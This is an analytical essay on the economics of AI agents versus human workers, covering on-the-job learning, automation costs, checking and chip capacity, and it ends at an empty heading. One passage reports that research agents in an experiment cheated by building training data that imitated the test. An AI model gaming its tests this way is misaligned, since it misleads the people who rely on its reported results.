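Patel wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) website that he had spent over a hundred hours trying to get AI models to help produce his podcast by tidying up transcripts and picking out clips to post online. He rated the results five out of ten, even though these tasks are short and involve only language, which should suit a language model. His human editors had become very good by noticing what he and the audience liked, and the models had no comparable way to improve. He kept paying a person for work that a model could technically do. He thought that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

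Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a biologist who had to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher told her it would be easy to train a model to do this. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and Patel doubted that it would pay to build a separate training program for each small part of one person's job. A person can learn such things from experience and a few words of feedback.

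The company could ask its staff to write down what they know, but Pathways AI cites a long line of research on tacit knowledge, which generally finds that even carefully structured interviews with experts leave most of it out. Patel compares the problem to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next student longer instructions. No beginner will play well on the first attempt, however good the instructions become.

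Patel's saxophone analogy probably overstates how hard it is to learn office work from text. A company's old messages and code history contain a lot of knowledge that nobody wrote up as instructions, and a copy of the model can read them. Patel expects text summaries to work better in software engineering than in most other fields.

### Why little remains from a day's work

A model does learn within a session. When Patel wrote essays with one, its suggestions for the first few paragraphs were bad, and he replaced them with his own. After that, it had enough examples of his taste to make good suggestions, but it no longer had those examples in the next session.

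Forking an agent copies what it has picked up so far, which answers part of this objection. But a session can hold only a limited amount of text, and Pathways AI notes that many problems involve orders of magnitude more relevant information than fits in a million tokens. Patel found that after Claude Code summarised a long session, it would often undo an improvement they had worked hard on together, because the summary left out the reason for it.

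*Learning in a world of notes* (2026), from the AI memory company Engram, describes saved notes as the main way today's agents accumulate knowledge. Engram gave a model a fixed set of good notes and trained it to use them, rewarding successful attempts. Accuracy on the company's tests rose by 7 to 20 percentage points, so an agent can evidently have the right notes and still use them badly. Notes also suit some lessons better than others. A feel for what one client will find insulting may be harder to write down than a strange billing rule.

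The other option is to change the weights. Pathways AI suggests updating them regularly for each team or organisation, perhaps every night, with information from the day's work. According to *Prosaic Continual Learning*, attempts to do this usually end in catastrophic forgetting, where new training damages skills the model already had. Otherwise the changes have to be very small, because a day's work provides little useful data.

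Replying to Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that the difference between how models and people learn is one of degree. People at work mostly learn by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and a training program could do much the same. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he said both abilities were improving. Greenblatt thought that fairly simple retraining would solve Patel's podcast problems, and that nobody had yet made it into an easy-to-use product.

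### Giving one lesson to every copy

Copying could eventually turn this weakness into a strength. Epoch AI's point about paying for training only once would also apply to what a model learns on the job. Patel thinks a model that pooled what all its copies learned would in effect be learning every job at once, and might soon far exceed human ability without any other advance.

A reader commenting on Patel's December essay argued that even if models need a thousand times as much experience as a person to learn a skill, tens of thousands of copies at work could together gather enough sooner than one person would. This seems plausible for work that many firms need, such as preparing ordinary tax returns. The argument is weaker for one company's billing system, because only a few copies will ever work on it. The company may also object to its supplier teaching competitors what those copies learned.

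Patel expects diminishing returns too. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot, the next thousand less, and the millionth might see nothing important that the others had missed.

Researchers have begun to test shared learning on a small scale. In *EpiCon*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) built a store of lessons that different AI systems can consult without any change to their weights. Adding lessons from a second system raised the first system's average score on eleven benchmarks by 2.1 to 3.2 points. The gain is modest, and the test questions have little in common with a year of work inside a firm.

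In his June 2025 post, Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, because he thinks it will soon automate AI research. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still said that a model able to solve Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, "can't be my video editor". He is as convinced as before that models don't learn on the job as well as people, but he now expects them to overcome this limit much sooner.

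### The last mile

Even if a model could learn any firm's peculiarities, someone would have to pay to teach it. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* examines this cost for computer vision, software that interprets images. Its example is a small bakery whose five bakers each cost $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their work checking ingredients. A system that did all the checking would save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to adapt and install. An industrial bakery could spread the same cost over many more bakers. The minimum viable scale is the size at which the system costs the same as having workers do the task.

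The researchers identified 414 tasks in American jobs that computer vision could take over in some way, and surveyed people who do them about the accuracy required. They judged 80% of the tasks technically possible to automate. Once they included the cost of adapting the systems, automation made financial sense for tasks that account for only 23% of the pay. A firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work, and even a firm with over a million would leave 15% to people. Cheaper systems would raise these figures slowly, because each further increase of the same size requires another proportional cut in costs.

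The 23% rises to as much as 88% if one supplier serves a whole industry at competitive prices. Copying makes such a service possible, so the last-mile argument is strong only where the work differs between firms.

### Stopping short of the whole job

Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, allow a firm to automate part of a task and leave the rest to a person. Slightly simplified, the cost of the task in their model is

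cost = *W*(1 − *δr*) + *κ*

where *W* is what the firm would pay people to do the whole task, *δ* is the share of the task that is visual, *r* is the share of the visual work the AI takes over, and *κ* is the cost of the AI. Each increase in *r* saves wages at a steady rate, but *κ* rises faster and faster as the required accuracy approaches perfection.

Suppose the task costs $100,000 in wages and is entirely visual. A system that does 80% of it costs $10,000, one that does 95% costs $20,000, and one that does all of it costs $60,000. Including wages for the work left over, the firm pays $30,000 with the first system, $25,000 with the second and $60,000 with the third. It buys the second and keeps a person for the remaining 5%.

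Li and colleagues trained image models in 80 different set-ups and fitted a formula to the results to find out how steeply the cost rises. For a choice between two categories, a small set-up replaces 80% of the labour. With four times the data, five times as many training steps and a model twenty times as large, the figure reaches only 91%. Less of the work is worth automating when there are more categories. In their economic model, it is best to automate nearly all of the bag sorting done by airport screeners, who use a handful of categories, but only part of the species identification done by zoologists, who may have to tell some 260 species apart.

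If each firm has to build its own system for each occupation, automation would save money on tasks that account for 10.8% of the wages paid for visual work. Partial automation makes up 8.4 percentage points of this and full automation 2.4. Over 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, mostly because they are small. The 10.8% figure is less than half the Brookings estimate, even though it includes partial automation and uses much the same list of tasks, so neither figure should be taken as precise.

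The result reverses if one system serves the entire economy. Automation is then cost-effective for 99.6% of visual work, and nearly all of that automation is full. Li and colleagues say partial automation is often the best choice even in the long run, but that conclusion depends on how widely firms can share a system. They treat the economy-wide case as an upper limit. It assumes that equivalent tasks in different firms can use the same model, which Patel's macrophage example gives reason to doubt.

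Both estimates also concern systems trained for particular visual tasks. A general model that can already interpret images might need only a page of instructions and a few examples, which would make it much cheaper to adapt to a particular task. Li and colleagues expect the same cost pattern in language models but did not measure it.

### Employees who hold back

Some of the missing knowledge belongs to employees who could teach it to an AI if they wanted to. *Incentives for Digital Twins* (Wu and Sundararajan, 2025) analyses when they would choose to. A digital twin here is an AI system that a worker trains to imitate their own way of working, for instance by supplying past work and correcting drafts.

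In the model, the manager can see whether a result is good but not how hard the worker tried, and therefore pays a bonus only for good results. Let *c* be what the effort costs the worker, π₁ the chance of a good result when the worker makes that effort, and π₀ the chance when the twin does the work alone. The smallest bonus that makes the effort worthwhile is

bonus = *c* / (π₁ − π₀)

If the twin usually succeeds alone, a lazy worker would usually collect the bonus anyway, so the manager has to offer a larger one to get real effort. Better twins can therefore raise the worker's pay, until the manager prefers to do without the worker. In the invented figures below, effort costs the worker $10 and a good result is worth $200 more to the firm than a bad one.

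| How much the worker teaches the twin | Good results, twin alone | Good results, with worker | Worker's average pay | Firm's gain with worker | Firm's gain with twin alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 30% | 70% | $17.50 | $122.50 | $60 |
| More | 60% | 85% | $34 | $136 | $120 |
| Everything | 80% | 90% | $90 | $90 | $160 |

A worker who taught the twin everything would lose the job, so one who thinks ahead stops before the firm would switch to the twin. Wu and Sundararajan call that point the displacement threshold. If a good result were worth $2,000 more than a bad one, the firm would keep the worker even in the last row. A surgeon can therefore safely teach a twin more than someone who makes pictures for blog posts can.

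Workers also have a reason to limit what they teach a twin that makes their job easier. If the effort in the first row cost $5 instead of $10, average pay would fall to $8.75, and the worker would be worse off even after counting the effort saved. Short-sighted workers ignore this and teach the twin all they can. Their risk of displacement is greatest in jobs where teaching the twin brings the largest immediate benefit. The firm may regret replacing them, because without their help the twin can fall behind as products and customers change.

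The model is purely theoretical, and it assumes that workers control what the AI learns. In practice an employer can often collect code changes, messages and recorded calls without anyone's help. Workers have more power over knowledge that leaves no such record. Wu and Sundararajan suggest that part-ownership of the twin might persuade them to share it, though each person's contribution would be hard to measure.

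### Who answers for the work

An investment bank that uses AI to value a company still needs somebody to vouch for the valuation. Wu and Sundararajan use this example to explain why an analyst might willingly improve such a system, since the bank would still need the analyst's judgement. If the valuation is badly wrong, the client will want someone to hold responsible, and a copy of the model has no money or professional licence to lose. The bank could accept the liability itself, as firms do for their machinery, so a person would have to sign every piece of work only if the law or the client requires it. But the bank would then want good evidence that the work was sound.

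Li and colleagues cite research by Agarwal and others, which found that people make less effort when they see a confident prediction from an AI. The research favours letting the AI decide the cases where it is confident and sending the uncertain ones to people, so nobody looks at most of the confident mistakes.

Careful checking also limits what a firm gains from extra copies. If checking a job takes a tenth as long as doing it, one person can check the work of ten people, however many copies are running. To get more work approved per checker, the firm has to check only a sample or have other copies do the checking, and the person who signs is then responsible for work they have never seen.

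## What an hour of work costs from an engineer and from an AI agent

The cost of a finished piece of work includes more than an engineer's salary or an AI agent's price per token. An employer also pays for recruiting the engineer and for the slow first months or, with an agent, for failed attempts and the time people spend checking results. A full comparison must include all of these costs, but only rough figures or guesses exist for several of them.

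### An engineer's hour

In *When AI Costs More Than the Engineer*, the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) puts the total cost of employing a senior software engineer, including pay, at $224,000 a year, or $112 an hour over 2,000 working hours. Dina (2026), in *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month*, reports that an American software engineer earns roughly $16,000 a month, or about $96 an hour. Anthropic pays its human researchers $150 an hour in one set of experiments.

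Recruitment costs are harder to estimate. SHRM's median of about $1,300 is probably far too low for an experienced engineer, so I assume $20,000. I also assume that the new engineer works at half speed for three months, which costs the employer $28,000 in lost output, and stays for four years. For schooling, from primary school to a degree, I assume $300,000 spread over a career of 80,000 hours.

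| Part of the cost | Amount | Hours it covers | Cost per hour | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | $224,000 a year | 2,000 | $112.00 | Salary from Tunguz, hours assumed |
| Recruitment | $20,000 | 8,000 | $2.50 | Assumed |
| Slow first months | $28,000 | 8,000 | $3.50 | Assumed |
| Schooling | $300,000 | 80,000 | $3.75 | Assumed |

The total is about $122, of which the employer pays $118 directly. Hiring adds more to the hourly cost when engineers leave sooner. For an engineer who left after a year, recruitment and lost output would cost $24 an hour instead of $6.

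The schooling figure looks too low, partly because it ignores interest and students' lost wages. If the $300,000 has to earn 5% a year over a 40-year career, schooling costs $8.74 an hour. Adding $160,000 for four years of lost earnings raises that to $13.40. But as Adam Smith argued, an educated worker's pay has to cover the cost of the education, so adding the full cost of schooling to the salary counts the student's share twice. Only the share that taxpayers cover is an additional cost.

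### One training bill, many copies

Suppose that training an AI model costs $1 billion and that each copy works 2,000 hours, the same as a person works in a year. The training cost per hour then depends almost entirely on the number of copies.

| Copies | Total hours | Training cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | $500,000 |
| 1,000 | 2 million | $500 |
| 100,000 | 200 million | $5 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 billion | $0.50 |

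With a thousand copies, the model's training alone costs over four times as much per hour of work as the engineer. Training costs less per hour than the engineer's schooling only above about 133,000 copies. If the copies ran day and night, about 30,000 would be enough, but replacing the model after six months would double the number needed.

The $1 billion is an assumption, and probably a high one for a single training run. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. He added that public estimates of their training compute had usually been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports Anthropic's clarification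 that the 10²⁶ figure includes the later stages of training, in which the model practises tasks. A commenter replied that the largest models may still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

Kaplan gave no price, but we can estimate one from the cost of renting chips. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If it runs at 40% of that in practice and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations take 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. Spread over two billion hours of work, that is 7 cents an hour.

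Besides the final training run, a developer pays for experiments, failed runs and researchers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. Much of that goes on serving customers. If half went on training and research, the yearly bill at that rate would be about $20 billion. The cost per hour of work is low only if the developer sells an enormous amount of it. It would be $10 an hour over two billion hours and $1 an hour over 20 billion.

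Taken together, Anthropic's customers appear to be paying for the training of its models as well as the running. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives the company's revenue as $65 billion a year at the autumn's rate, against compute spending of close to $40 billion. Even if 5,000 employees cost $500,000 each, as Tunguz supposes, that adds only $2.5 billion. Some customers on flat-rate plans surely use more than they pay for, but the price of a token therefore contains a share of the training cost, much as an engineer's salary contains a return on schooling.

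### Why the saving on schooling is small

Schooling explains only a small part of why an hour of work costs less from an AI agent than from an engineer. If an agent-hour costs $18, a figure from one large user of coding agents, the gap is $100 an hour. Schooling accounts for less than $4 of that, or about $13 with interest and lost earnings.

Employers pay most of the engineer's $112 because other employers want the same person. If schooling became free tomorrow, engineers' pay would hardly change until many more people had finished training, which would take years. A company that needs 500 people who know a rare programming language can hire them away from other employers by offering more, but this moves the shortage to those employers. An AI developer whose model can program in the language can start 500 copies the same afternoon if it has enough chips.

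The delay also costs money. If a new product would earn $2 million a year and the company needs a year to find the specialists to build it, the wait costs as much as schooling nearly seven engineers. An employer would willingly pay for that schooling if it made the engineers available immediately.

So the benefit of copying lies mainly in removing a limit on supply, and it shrinks if chips or good models are scarce themselves.

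### What agents cost now

In 2025, Epoch AI compared the cost of an engineer and an AI agent for a task such as an hour of debugging. The engineer would earn $50 to $100. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, needed 100,000 to a million tokens for tasks of that length. At $10 per million tokens, that cost $1 to $10.

Agents now process far more text. daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens* describes an OpenAI engineer who ran 100 copies of Codex, the company's coding agent, for 30 days. They used 603 billion tokens. If they all ran around the clock, each used about 8.4 million tokens an hour and cost $18 an hour. The average request was 79,000 tokens, so nearly all of this must have been reread context, which is cheap. The average price was a little over $2 per million tokens. Without a paid setting for faster replies, the bill would have been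 about $300,000, or $4 an hour per agent. If the agents were idle half the time, both costs would double per working hour.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train faults such as flattery and deception out of small models. Each agent cost roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour paid to human researchers. The $4 covers tokens, but not the chip each agent used for its experiments or anyone's time to check the findings. Agents in an earlier experiment, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, cost $22 an hour, including the cost of training the small models.

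An hour of agent work may cost even more at OpenAI. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by mid-August the median member of the research staff used more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and the person at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. If the top tenth each used at least $7,000 and the next four-tenths at least $600, the average was at least $940 per person a day. For each working day of human labour, the research staff ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work, or about 25 agent-hours. That works out to at least $38 an agent-hour, though the spending and hours figures may not cover exactly the same usage.

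| Agents | Cost per agent-hour | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' research agents | About $4 | Tokens |
| 100 coding agents, without faster replies | About $4 | Tokens |
| 100 coding agents, as run | About $18 | Tokens |
| Anthropic's earlier research agents | $22 | Tokens and the training of small models |
| OpenAI research staff | At least $38 | Tokens at customer prices |

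An agent-hour here is an hour of clock time. At $18 an hour, an engineer's hour of work would cost $3 if an agent finished it in ten minutes and $54 if it took three hours. None of these cases shows how much an engineer would have produced in the same time, so the table supports only the claim that agents are usually cheaper per hour.

### Paying for failures and checking

Let *h* be the hours an agent spends on one attempt at a task, *k* the cost of having a person check the result, and *s* the chance that the attempt succeeds. As before, *m* is the running cost of an hour and *F*/*N* the training cost per hour of work. If the agent keeps trying until a result passes, and each attempt has the same chance of success, it needs 1/*s* attempts on average. So

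cost of a finished task ≈ (*h*(*m* + *F*/*N*) + *k*) / *s*

A customer can use the price of an agent-hour instead of *m* + *F*/*N*, because that price already includes whatever share of the training cost the developer hopes to recover.

Three hypothetical tasks show how much the last two terms matter. Each task would take an engineer an hour, at $118, and the agent spends an hour on each attempt. Another engineer checks the agent's work at the same hourly rate.

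| Task | Agent-hour | Checking | Chance of success | Cost when finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine repair | $4 | 5 minutes, $10 | 95% | $15 |
| Ordinary new feature | $18 | 10 minutes, $20 | 80% | $48 |
| Change to a badly documented system | $40 | 30 minutes, $59 | 50% | $198 |

The agent costs an eighth as much as the engineer for the repair, but far more than the engineer for work on the badly documented system. For the new feature, checking is the largest cost. The feature would cost $25 even if tokens were free, so the employer would gain less from a further fall in AI prices than from a model whose work needed less checking.

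A sensible employer would eventually hand a failing agent's work to an engineer. If that happens after one failed attempt, the work on the badly documented system costs $158, which is still more than giving it to the engineer from the start. Most companies also review engineers' code, so the agent's cost should include only the checking it needs beyond that.

People still have to step in often. At OpenAI over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Chen and colleagues had other copies of the model check their research agents' code before each experiment. They excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs because the agents had cheated, for example by building training data that imitated the test. Automated checks like these cost little, but people still have to decide what counts as cheating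 and whether the checks can catch it.

Long tasks make failure much more expensive. Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, assumes that an agent has a half-life, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, and that its chance of success halves again with each further half-life. If *t* is the length of the task, *H* the half-life and *m* the hourly cost, then

agent's cost per success = *m* × *t* × 2^(*t*/*H*)

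An engineer's cost grows only in proportion to *t*. If an engineer costs $118 an hour and an agent costs $18, the agent is cheaper for tasks up to about 2.7 half-lives long.

Stakenborg overstates the case in concluding that only better reliability, not lower prices, can move this boundary by much. If the agent's price fell to $1.80, the boundary would move to six half-lives. But each further tenfold price cut would add only about 3.3 half-lives, whereas doubling the half-life doubles the maximum length of task the agent can profitably do.

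Employers can also avoid the problem by dividing up the work. An agent with a two-hour half-life completes an eight-hour task once in 16 attempts, so each success costs $2,304 on average, while an engineer would charge $944. Splitting the task into eight one-hour parts reduces the agent's total to about $430, including $20 of checking after each attempt. The saving depends on the parts being separate enough to check individually. A list of small repairs is easier to divide this way than the design of a new system.

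### Falling prices and dearer models

Stewart cites David Roodman and Luke Emberson at Epoch AI, who found that the cost of a given level of AI ability, measured by benchmark scores, has fallen by about 47% a quarter over the past three years. This compounds to the 13-fold yearly fall already mentioned. At that rate, a task that cost $10 would cost about 79 cents a year later and 6 cents the year after that. The price fell four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries.

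In other measurements, on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, the cost of reaching a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Over the same period, the cost of running the newest models on benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year.

The price of the best available result can rise while the price of matching last year's result falls. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, attributes the rise to reasoning models, which produce a long chain of working before they answer. These models do better on many tasks the longer they reason, so anyone who wants the best result can always spend more. Anyone who only needs last year's result can get it for less by using a smaller model or better chips.

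A firm choosing between an agent and an engineer needs to know how the cost of the newest agents compares with the time they save. If a new model costs eight times as much to run but finishes jobs that would take a person eight times as long, the cost per hour of human work is the same. The philosopher Ord tried to measure this in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), using a chart from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and a model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. The chart shows how each model's horizon lengthens as METR allows it to spend more on a task.

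Ord divided the spending by the horizon to get an hourly cost to compare with a human engineer's $120. At its cheapest, each model cost less than the engineer, from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 to $40 for OpenAI's o3. Costs rose steeply near the limit of the models' ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. On the longest tasks, o3 cost $350 an hour and still failed half of them.

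The models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord took this as moderate evidence that part of the progress in METR's results came from higher spending. He feared that the leading results were becoming "the Formula 1 of AI performance", impressive but too expensive for ordinary use, and expected businesses to lag further behind them over time.

The dollar figures are less reliable than they look. Ord says that his sample was small and that METR had estimated the prices of the OpenAI models, whose costs look most alarming, possibly several times too high. The hourly rates also come from dividing a model's spending limit by its horizon, which gives a figure well above what the model spends on a typical task. The limit has to be high because the horizon depends partly on occasional successes at tasks much longer than the horizon itself. METR's records of token use point to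 far lower costs. Successful runs near the horizon usually cost a few per cent of what a person would, with no sign of a rise from one model to the next.

Price doesn't yet seem to be what keeps agents from doing longer tasks in tests. But scoring in the tests is mostly automatic, so neither calculation includes the time a person spends checking the work. In a workplace, that time can cost more than the tokens.

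### When the AI bill exceeds the payroll

Some teams spend more on AI than on people, even if agents are much cheaper per hour. Bryan Catanzaro, who runs applied deep-learning research at Nvidia, said his team's compute cost was "far beyond the costs of the employees" (Axios, *AI can cost more than human workers now*, 2026). Uber's technology chief had spent his whole AI budget for 2026 by April. A Stockholm engineer thought he probably spent more than his salary on Claude (Landymore, *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*, 2026).

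These remarks concern the bill, which is price multiplied by quantity. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's VP of deep learning says AI workers are already 'far beyond* points out that Catanzaro didn't say whether he meant the total cost or the cost of a given amount of work. He also said "compute", not "agents", and a team that develops deep-learning systems needs many chips for its own experiments even if it never uses an agent.

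The same caution applies to AI developers. Tunguz estimates that Anthropic spends 2.3 times its payroll on compute, and multiplies a $224,000 salary by that ratio to get $515,000 per engineer. Most of that compute presumably trains models and answers customers' requests, so it is closer to a production cost than to the price of replacing staff. The estimate also assumes about $10 billion of compute for all of 2026, but Anthropic spent nearly that much in the third quarter alone.

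OpenAI's research staff are a better test, because the figures cover only their own use of agents. Their use averages at least $940 a day each, almost exactly what the $118-an-hour engineer costs for eight hours, although OpenAI's researchers certainly earn more than that. This buys each researcher about 25 hours of agent work a day. At $38, an agent-hour costs about a third as much as the engineer's hour, so three times as many agent-hours cost about the same in total. OpenAI itself pays less, because it covers the cost of the chips instead of paying the price it charges customers.

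Median spending rose from close to zero in February to about $150 a day in June and about $600 in late August, according to Willison's (2026) reading of OpenAI's chart. Willison guesses that the last jump came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, a better model raised the amount people wanted to buy. Spending can also rise when prices fall. If the price of an agent-hour halves and a firm buys three times as many, its bill rises by half.

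Sometimes the extra work is clearly worth having. In Anthropic's earlier experiment, the aim was to train a strong model with a weak one as its teacher, without losing the performance that a better teacher would have given it. Two researchers spent seven days on this and recovered 23% of the lost performance. Agents then recovered 97% with 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000. If the researchers worked eight-hour days at $150 an hour, their time cost $16,800, so the agents cost slightly more but recovered much more of the performance. The task suited the agents, though, because a program could score every attempt.

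Elsewhere the extra work may be worth very little. Landymore describes engineers competing to use the most tokens, some with monthly bills above $150,000, and says that Meta factors how much AI people use into their performance reviews. This gives people a good reason to run agents that produce nothing useful. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company warns that research as a whole probably isn't speeding up as much as such counts suggest. The supply of chips for experiments grew over the same period, which would have raised the number anyway.

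Most firms spend far less than these amounts. Among customers of the payments company Ramp, the median firm spent $11.38 per employee on AI in June 2026, according to Dina's figures. The top 10% of firms spent about $611 per employee and the top 1% spent $7,500, which is less than half of an engineer's monthly pay. Spending in the top 1% had grown by 14.1% in a month. At that pace it would pass $16,000 within six months, but one month's growth is a weak basis for a forecast.

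ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* cites a projection by the research firm Gartner that token costs could exceed the average developer's salary by 2028. This could happen even if agents don't become more expensive. If an agent costs $18 an hour and a developer costs $96, five or six agents working through the day would cost about as much as one developer.

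## How many copies the world's chips can run

The supply of chips limits how many AI agents firms can hire. If the world's chips can run only a few million agents, an hour of an agent's work will stay expensive and people will keep their bargaining power, as Noah Smith's argument from comparative advantage requires. If the chips can run billions, the price of that hour will fall towards the cost of running the agent, as Hanson's prediction about pay requires.

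### Counting workers in tokens

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many digital workers OpenAI had the chips to run. A digital worker is an amount of AI work equal to one person's working day, on tasks AI can do. Epoch divided the number of tokens OpenAI's models produced in a day by the number a person processes in a working day.

The researchers estimated OpenAI's daily tokens from its computing capacity and from its usage. They thought the company had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models, enough for roughly 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. For the usage estimate, they multiplied ChatGPT's roughly 4 billion daily messages by 4,000 tokens each, then added a quarter for outside software that uses the models, which gives 20 trillion. Their combined estimate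 was 19 trillion.

A person's working day is harder to measure in tokens. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Another estimate uses the 100,000 to a million tokens that GPT-5 needed for an hour-long software task, which comes to 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day.

| How to measure a person's day | Tokens per day | Digital workers at OpenAI |
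|---|---|---|
| Speed of thought | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Finished tasks, few tokens needed | 800,000 | 24 million |
| Finished tasks, many tokens needed | 8 million | 2.4 million |

Epoch AI's median estimate is that the world's chips can run 7 million copies, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. For comparison, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff.

Finished tasks seem the better measure, since employers pay for results, not thinking. But the token counts behind that measure are already out of date. The 100 coding agents in the last section each used about 8.4 million tokens an hour. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens would cover only about 280,000 working days. That figure would be far too low, because most of those tokens came from rereading old context, which takes little computation. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as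 cached prompts explode* that agents account for 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, against 1.4 trillion for people. Most of the agents' tokens also come from rereading, so token counts are no longer a good measure of the amount of work.

Some researchers instead start from the chips, dividing a company's computing power by that of a human brain. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, OpenAI's chips had the computing power of only about 100,000 workers, but nobody knows the brain's actual speed to within a factor of ten.

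Amodei's estimate of millions of copies assumes that a developer switches its training chips to running them. A training run of 10²⁶ operations over 100 days needs about 10¹⁹ operations a second. If each token takes as many operations as it does for GPT-5, the same rate would support roughly 2 to 14 million copies, each writing at the speed of human thought. Chips usually work less efficiently when they serve customers than when they train a model, which would reduce the number of copies. But the calculation also leaves out chips that took no part in the training, which a developer could use to run more.

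### From memory shipments to agents

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many AI agents the world's chips can run. They begin with high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip, because its supply limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They calculate how many Nvidia GB300 chips (or equivalents) the memory shipments projected for 2025 to 2027 would equip, then multiply by the number of agents each chip can run at once.

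They find that with today's most capable models, those agents could work as many hours a week as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. An agent running all 168 hours of the week counts as 4.2 employees working 40 hours each, so this range corresponds to roughly 33 to 170 million agents running at once. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient Chinese model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, matching the hours of 8 billion full-time workers. Stewart calls this the upper bound. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

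The factor of 4.2 compares hours worked and ignores how much gets done in each hour. An agent that finishes an hour's job in ten minutes does six times as much work as the factor implies, and one that usually fails does very little useful work. The factor also assumes that agents have work to do around the clock. If a firm can use its agents only while staff are at their desks to answer questions and check results, each agent replaces at most 40 hours of work a week, and the factor falls to 1.

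Not all of these chips will run agents for customers. Developers need many of them for training and experiments, and Li and Bye warn that delays in building data centres could leave others idle. For their revenue estimate, they assume that only 20% of the computing power serves paying customers. That would reduce the 140 to 700 million full-time equivalents to 28 to 140 million, which is still a very large workforce, though the low end is smaller than America's current one.

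### Why long jobs need so much memory

An agent with a long history takes up far more of a chip than a short chat. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains why by calculating how many tokens all the world's Blackwell chips (a recent Nvidia generation) could produce running a model like Kimi K2.6.

This model has a trillion weights, which fill 500 gigabytes of memory. To write a token, the chips have to read the weights from memory, which takes a rack of 72 chips about 0.9 milliseconds. In the same pass, they can write the next token for hundreds of other sessions. But each session also has its own cache, which the chips have to read separately for every token. The cache takes up about 0.28 gigabytes for a context of 8,500 tokens and about 4 gigabytes for one of 128,000.

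Processing a new context also takes disproportionately more computation as the context grows, because the chips compare each token with all the earlier ones. Epoch AI checked its calculation against 111 real test runs and lowered its estimates by about a third to match them. The last column below is the output divided by 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed Epoch AI thought users would accept.

| Context per request (tokens) | Output of all Blackwell chips (tokens a second) | Sessions at once |
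|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

These figures are for the end of 2025 and cover about 40% of the world's AI computing power. The 14 million figure is probably too low for real agents, because the calculation includes processing the whole context for each request, while an agent's supplier can reuse most of it from the cache.

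But the cache from long sessions fills the high-bandwidth memory, so operators have to move some of it to ordinary memory or solid-state drives, according to SemiAnalysis. Downing reports that this is adding to a general shortage of memory.

The number of copies also depends on how fast each one must run. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays real coding sessions of up to 200 turns and finds the largest number of agents a system can serve at 20, 60 or 180 tokens a second each. As more agents run, the system's total output rises but each agent slows down.

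Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, gives an extreme example of trading number of copies for speed. A hypothetical 1,000 chips of the kind a leading developer might have in 2027 could run 440,000 copies of a very large model at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. The fast copies each work 30 times as quickly but together produce about a fifteenth as many tokens. A developer in a hurry to finish one piece of research might accept the lower output, but an insurer with 12,000 separate claims to check would not.

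### Memory, power and buildings

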